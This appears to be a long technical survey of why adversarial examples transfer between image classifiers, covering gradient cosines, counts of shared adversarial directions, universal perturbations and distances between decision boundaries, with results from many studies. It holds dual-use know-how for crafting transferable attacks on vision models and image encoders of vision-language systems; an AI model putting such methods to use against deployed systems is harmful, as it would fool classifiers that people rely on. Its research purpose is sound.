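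Large perturbations often transferred even though the gradients agreed only slightly. Liu and colleagues measured perturbations by their root-mean-square change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, which is the l2 length divided by √d. They took a single l2 step along one network's gradient with a root-mean-square change of about 23, or an l2 length of 35 if colours run from 0 to 1. A change this large is quite visible. The other networks classified only 7% to 25% of the resulting images correctly. A multi-step attack with root-mean-square changes of only 1.2 to 1.6 fooled the source network on all 100 images but rarely fooled the others.

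The table groups the ten pairs of networks by their cosine and averages the target's error rate within each group, in both directions of transfer.

| Networks | Cosine | Target errors, change of 1.2 to 1.6 | Target errors, change of about 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 | 0.04 | 15% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 and each other ResNet | 0.03 | 10% | 83% |
| VGG-16 and each other network | 0.02 | 9% | 82% |
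| GoogLeNet and each ResNet | 0.01 | 3% | 82% |

Transfer rises with the cosine for small perturbations, but the cosine makes no visible difference for large ones. This would be expected if the cosine governs transfer only while the first-order approximation holds, but the attacks also differ in method, and ten pairs and 100 images are a small sample. Architecture could also explain the rise at small perturbations, because the most closely related networks have the highest cosines.

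### Can a cosine of 0.02 fool anything?

With a cosine of 0.02, a change of 23 per colour value moves the image by only 0.02 × 23 = 0.46 per colour value along the target's gradient. The remaining 99.96% of the change's squared length lies in directions that, to first order, don't affect the target's loss. Random noise of the same size would typically move the image by 23 × 0.0026 = 0.06 along the target's gradient, and half the time it would move it towards a lower loss.

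Whether 0.46 is enough depends on how far these images lie from the target's boundary. The gentle attack gives an upper limit on the average distance, because it fooled each network on every image with an average change between 1.2 and 1.6 and did not look for the smallest change that would work. If the boundary were that far away, 0.46 would cover about a third of the distance, which would leave most of the transfer unexplained.

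However, the limit may be much too high. The gentle attack between the two largest ResNets moved images only 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05 along the target's gradient, but it caused 15% errors. Between GoogLeNet and the ResNets, it moved them about 0.012 and caused 3% errors. Random noise with a root-mean-square change of 4.9 moves an image by about 0.013 along the gradient, and it caused an average of 2% errors in Liu and colleagues' tests. Noise of 23.6 moves it by 0.06 and caused 23%. So perturbations that differed almost twentyfold in total size had roughly similar effects when they moved the image a similar distance along the target's gradient. If a movement of 0.05 or 0.06 is enough to cause errors on a sixth to a quarter of the images, a movement of 0.46 could well be enough for most of them.

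This reconciliation is rough. The published cosines have only two decimals, so 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Noise also pushes images the wrong way half the time, so some of its errors must have another cause. And the calculation treats the loss as linear over a step of 23, which it is not. When Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 misclassified it over four separate intervals, with correct answers in between. In their plots of the surrounding decision regions, which a later section covers, even a step against the gradient left the correct region much sooner than a random step.

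Transferred attacks sometimes do more damage than direct ones, which is another sign that first-order reasoning has limits. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they corrupted models' training data, a setting to which they had extended the same derivation. The ratio of transferred to direct damage sometimes exceeded 1, the maximum value of a cosine. They attributed this to smoother source models, on which an attacker can find better optima than on the target itself.

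### Averaging away the noise

Wu and colleagues proposed that a network's gradient at a single input is a poor sample of its behaviour nearby. The loss surface has fine ripples that belong to one network alone, on top of a broader slope that accurate networks share. To recover the slope, they averaged the source's gradient over m noisy copies of the image,

G(x) = (1/m) Σ ∇J(x + ξⱼ), with ξⱼ drawn from a normal distribution,

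using noise with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured cosines on 5,000 ImageNet images for two transfers, from VGG-13 to VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13. In both, the averaged gradient had a higher cosine with the target's ordinary gradient than the raw one did, and the cosine kept rising as m grew.

To estimate how much similarity noise of this kind could hide, suppose that each gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and that the private parts are unrelated to each other. If the shared part makes up a fraction a of each gradient's length, the cosine between the two gradients is a², so a measured cosine of 0.02 means that a is 0.14. Removing the private part from the source gradient alone would raise the cosine to 0.14. A step of 23 would then move the image 3.3 rather than 0.46 per colour value along the target's gradient, well beyond the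 1.2 to 1.6 at which direct attacks had already succeeded.

The same assumption helps explain why a long transferred step does nearly as well as a long direct one. Only 14% of the target's own gradient would follow the shared slope, and the rest would follow ripples that change direction before the step ends, so over a long step both attacks would depend mainly on the shared part. In Liu and colleagues' test, the source network classified 1% to 5% of images correctly after a direct step of 23, and the other networks classified 7% to 25% correctly after the transferred step.

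The gain from averaging gradients depends on how wide the ripples are. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured the cosine between a network's gradient at an image and its gradient at very slightly perturbed copies, and found 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.85 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If all of that disagreement were noise specific to the network, removing it from the ResNet-50 would raise its cosine with another network by a factor of only 1/√0.64, or 1.25, which turns 0.02 into 0.025. Any large gain has to come from averaging over ripples wider than those tiny perturbations, and Wu and colleagues used noise strong enough to do that.

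Averaged gradients also made stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues compared them with ordinary multi-step attacks under an l-infinity budget of 15/255, allowing each attack 100 gradient computations per image. The success rate of attacks from DenseNet-121 against ResNet-152 rose from 50.1% to 80.6%, and from VGG-13 against DenseNet-121 it rose from 24.1% to 49.2%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, averaging did not help one-step attacks against a ResNet from LeNet, an old network with only 76.9% accuracy. Their success rate was 29.0% before and 28.7% after. Wu and colleagues suspected that LeNet had not learned the data well enough for its boundary to resemble those of accurate networks. If so, averaging out the noise would have uncovered little gradient that the two networks shared.

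The same experiments showed that transfer can be asymmetric. In five-step attacks with a budget of 15/255, adversarial examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The cosine between two gradients, averaged or not, is the same in both directions, so Wu and colleagues concluded that no symmetric notion of similarity can explain transfer by itself. The first-order account allows for asymmetry, because swapping the models' roles changes the target's gradient size, its distance from the boundary, and the sign ratio that governs l-infinity attacks, but the cosine alone is not enough to predict which direction will work.

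### Choices that change the number

Published cosines are hard to compare because researchers compute them in different ways. Liu and colleagues used the loss log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class, while most others use the cross-entropy, −log p. This difference does not affect the cosine between two models, because the gradients of both losses are positive multiples of −∇p and so point in the same direction. The direction does change if the loss involves a particular wrong class, as in a targeted attack. The cosine also changes if one compares the derivatives of all the output probabilities together, as Adam and colleagues did, so their values of 0.19 to 0.95 are not on the same scale as Liu and colleagues' values of 0.01 to 0.04.

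Dropping the sign of the cosine matters more. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that makes models' gradients diverge, defines "gradient consensus" as the squared cosine. This treats cosines of −0.3 and 0.3 as equal, although a small step along the source's gradient would make the target more confident in the right answer at −0.3 and less confident at 0.3. Squares and absolute values also don't cancel out when averaged over many images. Gradients that shared a 1,000-dimensional subspace but were otherwise unrelated would have an average signed cosine of about zero and an average absolute cosine of about 0.025, as large as the signed averages between the ImageNet networks.

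Gradient similarity also depends on the images at which it is measured. Most studies average over unaltered images that the models classify correctly, but a multi-step attack follows gradients at altered images, where the cosine may be quite different. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack that, in each round, takes a short step along each of several source models' gradients in turn, starting each step where the last one ended, and then moves the image in the overall direction of the sequence. The paper shows that this moves the image towards places where the sources' gradients have higher cosines, a change that measurements at the original image would miss. With six source models and an l-infinity budget of 16/255, the attack fooled a vision transformer about 30 percentage points more often than the momentum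 attack on which it builds.

The ranking of model pairs by transfer can depend on how the perturbations are scaled. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 networks whose wiring follows a map of the fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. The average cosine was 0.14 among the fly networks and −0.08 among convolutional networks of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights. When every source had the same perturbation bound (0.08 or 0.032, depending on the contrast of the stimulus), transfer was also higher among the fly networks, at 61% compared with 50% among the convolutional networks. When the perturbations were instead scaled to each source's own threshold, the order reversed, with 15% transfer among the fly networks and 29% among the convolutional networks. The convolutional figures rest on only six ordered pairs in each condition, so neither ordering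 is reliable.

### Models trained to resist attacks

Robust models, which are trained on adversarial examples, have much steadier gradients. In *The Scissors Effect*, the cosine between a robust network's gradients at an image and at slightly perturbed copies of it was 0.98 to 1.00. If small local variations unique to each network's gradients keep the cosines between ordinary networks low, the gradients of different robust networks should be more similar.

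Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argued that the cosine between full gradients is a poor guide for robust models because it treats every pixel as an active contributor, when these models ignore most of them. They instead replaced each derivative with its sign (+1 or −1) if its absolute value exceeded 0.00001 and with 0 otherwise, then took the cosine between two models' resulting maps. Averaged over 100 images, this cosine was near zero between ordinary ImageNet classifiers and between ordinary and robust ones, but consistently positive among four robust classifiers with different architectures.

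Wang, Zheng and colleagues' objection to the ordinary cosine is not entirely convincing. Derivatives close to zero contribute almost nothing to a cosine, so it already discounts pixels the model ignores. The map differs by giving all the remaining pixels equal weight, however large their derivatives are. This could make it a better predictor for l-infinity attacks, which move every pixel by the same amount, but they did not test the two measures against each other. The map has a clearer advantage for defences that have no usable gradient, such as compressing an image as a JPEG before classifying it. For these they built a similar map from the way the processed image responds to random noise.

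Transfer rates among robust models are low partly because these models are hard to fool even with direct attacks. Under an l-infinity budget of 4/255, a ten-step attack crafted on one robust classifier fooled the others on 1.4% to 13.6% of images. A direct attack of the same strength fooled them on 14.2% to 42.0%, so the transferred attack achieved 10% to 32% of the direct success rate. An attack crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that model on every image, but fooled three ordinary classifiers of newer designs on an average of 2.8% of images.

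The pattern was stronger in systems that answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the image encoder, the network that converts an image into numerical input for the language model. At 4/255, attacks crafted on one robust encoder were 43% to 91% as successful on another as direct attacks, but attacks crafted on the ordinary encoder, CLIP, almost never worked on a robust one. However, the robust encoders are not independent, because their developers all fine-tuned them from CLIP.

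Liu and colleagues' high transfer rates may partly reflect their older networks, which were much easier to fool with large perturbations. Random noise alone gave those networks error rates of 14% to 33% at a root-mean-square change of 23.6. The ten-step attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the three newer classifiers only 6.2% of the time on average, even with a budget of 16/255. Yet when Wang, Zheng and colleagues crafted the attack on a robust Swin transformer at 16/255, it fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, although the maps of robust and ordinary models have almost nothing in common. They suspect that such large perturbations damage the image itself, so that many models fail without sharing any adversarial direction. At 4/255, where that is less likely, examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

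## How many dimensions do transferable perturbations span?

Cosine similarity compares one direction from each model, but at a typical input many other perturbations also fool a model. Tramèr and colleagues proposed that two models share a multidimensional space of these perturbations. They argued that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, and estimated that two networks trained on MNIST share about 25 dimensions. The interpretation of this estimate depends on how they counted the dimensions.

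### Dividing one gradient among many directions

The gradient-aligned adversarial subspace method relies on a first-order approximation of the loss. If a model misclassifies an input once its loss has risen by γ, then to first order a perturbation r causes misclassification when r · g ≥ γ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method looks for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that meet this condition, each with an l2 length of at most ε.

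A lemma limits how many there can be. If k mutually perpendicular unit vectors u₁, ..., uₖ all have a cosine of at least α with g, then k is at most 1/α². To prove this, project g onto each vector. The projection onto uᵢ has length uᵢ · g, which is at least α‖g‖₂. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the squares of the projections add up to no more than the squared length of g:

‖g‖₂² ≥ Σ (uᵢ · g)² ≥ k α² ‖g‖₂².

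Dividing by ‖g‖₂² gives kα² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/α². This limit, rounded down to a whole number, can always be reached if it does not exceed the number of input dimensions d. We can rotate k perpendicular axes together until the gradient makes the same angle with each, as the diagonal of a cube does with its three edges. Every axis then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient, which is at least α.

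To apply the lemma, write each perturbation as rᵢ = εuᵢ. The condition rᵢ · g ≥ γ then becomes uᵢ · g ≥ γ/ε, so

α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂) and k = (ε‖g‖₂ / γ)², rounded down.

The correct formula is α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂), but the paper prints its inverse, which would mean that a larger budget allows fewer directions. With the correct formula, an α of 0.15 allows 44 directions and an α of 0.2 allows 25. If the loss were exactly linear, γ/‖g‖₂ would be the distance to the decision boundary along the gradient, and α would be that distance as a fraction of the budget. Doubling the budget quadruples the number of directions. Since γ is usually unknown, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the set with the most perturbations that fooled the model.

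They left the l-infinity version as an open problem, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) solved it for some values of k. Its k perpendicular perturbations each change every pixel, with signs taken from a regular Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular and have equal sums. For k = 4, each perturbation follows the sign of the gradient on three quarters of the pixels and opposes it on the rest, which gives half the full attack's gain on average. In general, each perturbation achieves 1/√k of the full gain, the same fraction as under l2. Giving each perturbation its own share of the pixels would also make them perpendicular, but each would achieve only 1/k of the full gain.

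### The counts on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues ran their method on MNIST with an l2 budget of 5, about three times the average perturbation length that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool a network on every test digit. They crafted perturbations on a fully connected network and tested them on a deeper one, then did the same with two convolutional networks of different architectures. They also ran two other searches on fully connected networks. The table gives averages per test image.

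| Networks | Search | Transfer rate of a single perturbation | Directions that fool the source | Directions that fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected | Second-order | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The most vulnerable inputs had over 200 adversarial directions on the fully connected source network. About 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only 15% between the convolutional ones.

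The second-order search adds the curvature of the loss to the first-order approximation, finds the best perturbation, and then looks for the best one perpendicular to it. ReLU networks have no curvature within each linear piece, so Tramèr and colleagues used a source network with smooth units. Its curvature was still so slight that the best perturbation lay almost exactly along the gradient. The best perturbation perpendicular to the gradient did not fool the network, so the search found only one direction. The gradient-aligned method finds more because it chooses perpendicular directions that are each partly aligned with the gradient.

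The convex search covers only the region around the image where the source network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of the inputs, but few perpendicular ones, and for 70% of the inputs none of them transferred. That region is specific to the source network, and perturbations that only just cross the source's boundary fail on the target if the target's boundary lies slightly further out.

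On the DREBIN malware data, Tramèr and colleagues ranked the binary features by their influence on the source network's output and divided the top ones into groups of at most ten. No two groups share a feature, so flipping one group at a time gives perpendicular perturbations. On average, 42 of these perturbations fooled the source, and 22 of those also fooled the target.

### One shared direction with room to spare

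A pair of linear classifiers can produce almost the same numbers as the fully connected networks. Suppose the two classifiers have identical weights, and an input lies 0.75 from the first boundary and 1 from the second. With a budget of 5, α is 0.15 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, so 44 perpendicular perturbations can fool the first and 25 can fool both. Yet a perturbation affects either classifier only by moving the input along one direction in the 784-dimensional input space. A count of 25 is therefore compatible with two models that share a single direction, if the input lies close to both boundaries relative to the budget.

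For real networks, the count does add some information. A perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.2 has 96% of its squared length perpendicular to the gradient. In a linear model this perpendicular movement does not weaken the attack, but in a network it could easily carry the input back into a region it classifies correctly. In the fully connected networks it usually did not, even on the target model. The adversarial region is therefore wide around the shared direction, but this does not show how many separate weaknesses the networks share.

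Tramèr and colleagues also drew random points of length 5 from the space that the perturbations span at each input. In the fully connected networks, these points fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. In the convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%. If the loss is nearly linear, these rates are too high for points drawn evenly from the whole space. Each point v has an opposite point −v, and if one raises the loss, the other lowers it, so at least half the points should fail. The rates may therefore be weaker evidence for a shared subspace than they seem.

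The rates make sense if the points were combinations of the perturbations with positive weights. Each perturbation has only a small cosine with the gradient, but a random positive combination of them typically has a cosine of around 0.8, so it is almost an ordinary gradient attack. This would explain why the points fooled the targets nearly as often as a single gradient-aligned perturbation did (89% against 94%, and 63% against 69%), and why random points could fool the convolutional target so often even though only 15% of the individual directions transferred.

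Two randomly oriented 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at the origin, because 44 + 44 is far below 784. Any substantial overlap between two models' adversarial subspaces must come from some relation between the models, discussed in a later section.

Pixel clipping also means that the 44 and 25 are counts of successful perturbations rather than exact numbers of dimensions. After adding a perturbation, Tramèr and colleagues clipped every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1, and over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are already at one of those limits, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the construction for 100 MNIST images and found that no two perturbations were exactly perpendicular after clipping. The lemma's limit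 applies only to perpendicular vectors, since any number of non-perpendicular vectors can lie close to a single direction.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites 25 as the number of dimensions that transferable examples may span, and argues that testing a system against every transferred attack may be infeasible. But that figure comes from one pair of small digit classifiers at one large perturbation budget. In the same experiment, the convolutional pair had only about two dimensions.

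### How few dimensions does an attacker need?

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let projected gradient descent change each image only within a randomly chosen subspace, for example a random selection of colour values. They tested many perturbation budgets and subspace sizes on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

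The success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(k/d) under an l2 budget ε, and on εk/d under an l-infinity budget ε, where k is the dimension of the subspace and d that of the image. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the l2 budget, or a hundred times the l-infinity budget, to reach the same success rate. At a fixed budget, success fell sharply only once the subspace had fewer than about 10% of the dimensions.

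A linear classifier has the same pattern. An l2 attacker can use only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, and a random k-dimensional subspace contains k/d of the gradient's squared length on average. Under l-infinity, each pixel adds to the gain separately, so perturbing a random fraction k/d of the pixels gives k/d of the gain on average. Godfrey and colleagues took the close fit as support for the view that adversarial examples result from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions.

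The same reasoning links these experiments to the count of gradient-aligned directions. If the loss is linear, a random k-dimensional subspace contains an adversarial perturbation within the l2 budget once √(k/d) reaches α, which requires k to be about α²d. Since the gradient-aligned count is 1/α², the two numbers multiply to d. An MNIST digit with 44 gradient-aligned directions should therefore have an adversarial example in a typical random subspace of 18 dimensions. Both numbers depend on how the budget compares with the distance to one model's boundary. Godfrey and colleagues attacked each network directly and did not test transfer.

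In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) proved a more general version for subspaces of any orientation. If the gradient does not change too quickly, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by perturbing them within a subspace has a lower bound that depends on the inputs' distances to the boundary and on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. They used the bound to explain an earlier attack that changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. Those coordinates are about 1% of the dimensions but capture about a tenth of the gradient's length.

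An attacker who knows the gradients at many inputs can do much better than one who uses a random subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues collected a model's gradient directions at 1,000 inputs and found the direction along which they varied most. They added this one vector to other images to attack a network that separated MNIST 0s from 8s, and the share of images that fooled the network rose rapidly with the perturbation budget. Their bounds could also apply to transfer if one built the subspace from a source model's gradients and measured how much of a target model's gradients it contained, but their experiments used one model at a time.

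### Beyond the first direction

The linear account implies a limit on how many adversarial directions a greedy search can find. The search takes the shortest perturbation that fools the model, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. In a linear classifier with ten classes, nine flat boundaries separate the correct class from the others. The shortest perturbations all lie in the space spanned by the nine perpendiculars to these boundaries, so the search can find at most nine directions.

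Paiton and colleagues ran such a search on CIFAR-10, with an optimiser that kept the pixels valid and the perturbations exactly perpendicular. It found 50 directions for each of the 100 test images, and they stopped it there to save computing time. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. In a normally trained ResNet-50, a step of l2 length 0.25 reduced the accuracy to 1.9% in the first direction and to 10.5% in the tenth. A step of length 0.5 in any of the first ten directions fooled the network on every image.

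This is much better evidence for a many-dimensional adversarial region than the gradient-aligned count, because a flat boundary cannot produce it, even one well within the perturbation budget. The second-order search on MNIST found only one direction because it relied on an approximation at the original image, whereas Paiton and colleagues optimised through the network itself. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within each subspace and found that it was about as close between the axes as along them. However, in the ordinary network, up to 60% of the sampled directions reached a boundary only outside the valid pixel range, and Paiton and colleagues excluded those directions.

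The search found fewer directions on MNIST. Over 95% of the images had fewer than 30, even with no limit on perturbation length, though optimisation was difficult because so many pixels are at the edge of their range. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 44 gradient-aligned directions at a budget of 5, unless clipping inflated that average or the networks differed greatly.

Adversarial training increased the distance to the decision boundary along the later directions. In a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with l2 perturbations of up to 0.5, a step of length 1 reduced accuracy to 36% in the first direction and 74% in the tenth. Adversarially trained networks therefore have fewer adversarial directions within a given perturbation budget, and their nearest boundary is also further away.

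Paiton and colleagues measured each network separately and did not test one network's directions on another. They trained five MNIST networks of each kind from different random starting points, and the number and lengths of the directions were similar in all five. This similarity does not establish a shared subspace, because two networks could have the same number of equally long directions with unrelated orientations.

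### Perturbations that work on most images

Comparing many images, instead of many directions at one image, reveals another kind of low-dimensional structure. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single vectors that change a network's answer on most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current vector fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would push that image over the boundary and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. With 10,000 images and an l-infinity limit of 10/255, the vectors changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of new images.

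They also tried each network's vector on the other five. The share of changed answers ranged from 39% to 74%, and the vector from VGG-19 changed at least 53% of answers on every network. These shares include images that a network already misclassified without the vector, so they are not strict transfer rates.

To find out why such vectors exist, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that fooled one network, CaffeNet, on each image. Each of these perturbations meets the decision boundary at a right angle. The team then computed the singular vectors of the collection, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the collection each accounts for. The first few accounted for far more than they would if the perturbations pointed in random directions. A random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, with an l2 length of 2,000 on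 the 0 to 255 scale, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images. Random noise of the same length fooled it on 10%, and the algorithm's vector fooled it on 85%.

Universal perturbations are possible when the perpendiculars to the decision boundary span few dimensions. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the boundary near each image is flat and its perpendiculars lie in an m-dimensional subspace, the length a universal perturbation needs grows only with √m, because a random vector in the subspace typically has 1/√m of its length along each perpendicular. For random noise, the required length grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 224 by 224 colour image with m = 100, the universal perturbation needs to be 10 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 388 times for random noise.

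Flat boundaries cannot explain the whole effect. A vector v that pushes images of one class towards a flat boundary pushes images of the class on the other side away from it, so the theorem guarantees only that either v or −v fools each image. The normals to the decision boundaries of deep networks also span more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound on the length of v is loose.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for directions in which the decision boundary curves around an image, so that moving either way crosses it. They averaged the curvature over 100 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet, a small network, and took the most strongly curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace these directions span, a fifth as long as the noise required to fool the network on most images, fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. That rate was close to that of the original algorithm, which needed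 at least 2,000 images, and well above the rate for random vectors from the space spanned by perpendiculars to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined, with a negative average near the images in ordinary networks. The two results are compatible if the boundary curves around the images in only a few directions.

This curvature work includes the most direct comparison of two networks' subspaces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curved subspace for two architectures, LeNet and Network in Network, and measured the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first few angles were very small, much smaller than those between random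 subspaces. Similarly, on ImageNet, the boundary of VGG-16 usually curved around the image in a direction computed from CaffeNet. Unlike the gradient-aligned count, these small angles cannot be explained by one gradient and a large budget. They show that the networks share several directions, though only for a few pairs of old networks and for directions that work across images.

Both kinds of structure may depend on ordinary training. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 36% of images, but an adversarially trained one on only 1.7%. Part of this drop may occur because the adversarially trained network's boundary is further from the images, so perturbations of the same size cross it less often.

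*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tests overlap differently, using neural networks that predict brain responses to images. It takes the direction to which one model is most sensitive and measures the fraction of its squared length that lies in the subspace of another model's k most sensitive directions. For a random direction in d dimensions, this fraction would be k/d on average. The perturbations strongly affected the model they came from but had little effect on others, especially among standard networks. Those from models trained for robustness transferred somewhat better. The result may not hold for classifiers, which output a class instead of a brain response, but it shows that models can make similarly accurate predictions while differing in their most sensitive directions.

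## How close are the decision boundaries of different models?

Two models can differ in their most sensitive directions and still share adversarial examples. An adversarial example transfers if the perturbation that moves an input across the source model's decision boundary also moves it across the target's, so the distance between the two boundaries matters. Some researchers measure this distance along straight lines from an input, and others map the classes that each model assigns to the points of a plane.

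### How far past the boundary an attack must go

Let mₛ and mₜ be the source's and the target's minimum distances in some direction, meaning the shortest steps that change their answers, and let Δ = |mₛ − mₜ| be the inter-boundary distance. If the target's boundary comes first, every step long enough to fool the source also fools the target. If the source's boundary comes first, then mₜ = mₛ + Δ, and a step of length ε fools both models only if

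ε − mₛ > Δ.

To transfer, an adversarial step must go past the source model's boundary by more than the gap between the two models' boundaries. This assumes that a model's answer stays wrong once the step has crossed its boundary, which is not always true. In Liu and colleagues' test, ResNet-152 returned to the right answer several times along VGG-16's gradient.

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation barely crosses the first model's decision boundary, so its examples should transfer badly. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations rarely fooled a second network, but they often did when made about 65% longer.

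*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a study of how boundaries move when a network's weights are stored less precisely, includes a bound that helps explain the size of the gap between two models' boundaries. Let g be a model's score for one class minus its score for another, so that the boundary between the classes is where g = 0. Suppose that two models' values of g differ by at most η near the boundary, and that g changes by at least μ per unit of distance there. At any point on the first model's boundary, the second model's g is then within η of zero, so the second boundary is at most about η/μ away. If η is 1 and μ is 10, the boundaries are at most about 0.1 apart. For the same disagreement in scores, models with steeper scores therefore have closer boundaries, and steep scores also make a model easier to fool. The study compares a network with its compressed copy, so η is small, but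 nothing limits η for networks trained separately.

### Digits and Android apps

Tramèr and colleagues measured both distances for logistic regression, an SVM and a fully connected network, on MNIST and on the DREBIN malware data. From each test input they moved along a line in steps of 0.05 until the model's prediction changed. They used three directions: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example made on the source model with a perturbation of l2 norm 5, and towards a random input that the source model assigned to another class.

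On average, the boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance to the source model's boundary. For logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary was about 4 away in the direction of another class, and the gaps to the other models' boundaries were below 1.

A gap between two models' boundaries that is smaller than the distance from the input to a boundary is only weak evidence that the boundaries are related. Two accurate models usually classify both the input and the nearest input of another class correctly, so both boundaries must cross the line between those inputs. If each crossed it at an independent random point, the average distance to a boundary would be half the line's length and the average gap a third of it, so the gap would be two thirds of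 the distance even though the boundaries were unrelated. The ratio for logistic regression was below a quarter, which is much stronger evidence.

In the adversarial direction, the average distance to a network's boundary was 1.64 and the average gap to another network's boundary was 0.32. Their sum, 1.96, is well within the budget of 5. The sum can be much larger for some images, but Markov's inequality limits how many. A nonnegative quantity that averages 1.96 can exceed 5 in at most 1.96/5, or 39%, of cases, so a step of length 5 must reach both boundaries for at least 61% of the images. Tramèr and colleagues measured a 94% transfer rate between two similar networks, well above this minimum.

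When they replaced the target with an adversarially trained network, the gap rose to 0.63 and the sum to 2.27. They concluded that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary and protects a model mainly by making its gradients less useful to a direct attacker. This may have been true of early adversarial training, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Paiton and colleagues studied had boundaries much farther from the images.

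The SVM was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was because their implementation trains a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from all the others, which gives the attacker a different problem to solve. The large gaps agree with Charles and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made on SVMs were only slightly more effective than noise against neural networks.

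On DREBIN, the pattern was the same for l1 and l2 distances. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not round features to 0 or 1 in this test, because rounding would have made the line search too coarse, so most of the points they tried do not correspond to any real app.

### Distances on photographs

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, measured how far ImageNet images must move along the sign of the source model's gradient to cross the target model's decision boundary. With Inception-v3 as the source, the average distance in the l-infinity norm was 36 to 40 intensity levels for three ordinary networks and 55 for an adversarially trained one. All four distances are more than twice the common perturbation budget of 16.

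To find a better direction, they then moved each image in 20 random directions until it was just inside the source's boundary, and averaged the gradients at those points. This reduced the average distance to the three ordinary targets to between 19 and 22 levels. It also raised the cosine between the gradients of Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 from 0.016 to 0.023. The table compares this attack with an older one that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. It gives distances for the first step of each attack and success rates for the full multi-step attacks.

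| Target | Distance, random resizing | Success | Distance, boundary gradients | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 38.9 | 48.3% | 21.2 | 64.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.1 | 38.2% | 19.2 | 59.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.8 | 31.8% | 21.8 | 48.4% |

For each target, the direction with the shorter distance transferred better, but distance does not predict which target is easiest to fool. With random resizing, ResNet-152 had the nearest boundary but the lowest success rate. One possible reason is that a few images with very distant boundaries can dominate the average distance, whereas the success rate depends on how many boundaries are within the budget. Another is that later steps of an attack do not follow the first direction.

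### A plane around one photograph

Liu and colleagues varied a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's input gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. They recorded the label that each of their five ImageNet networks gave to each point on this plane. In every network, the correctly labeled points formed a patch around the photograph, and the outlines of the five patches nearly coincided, even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another.

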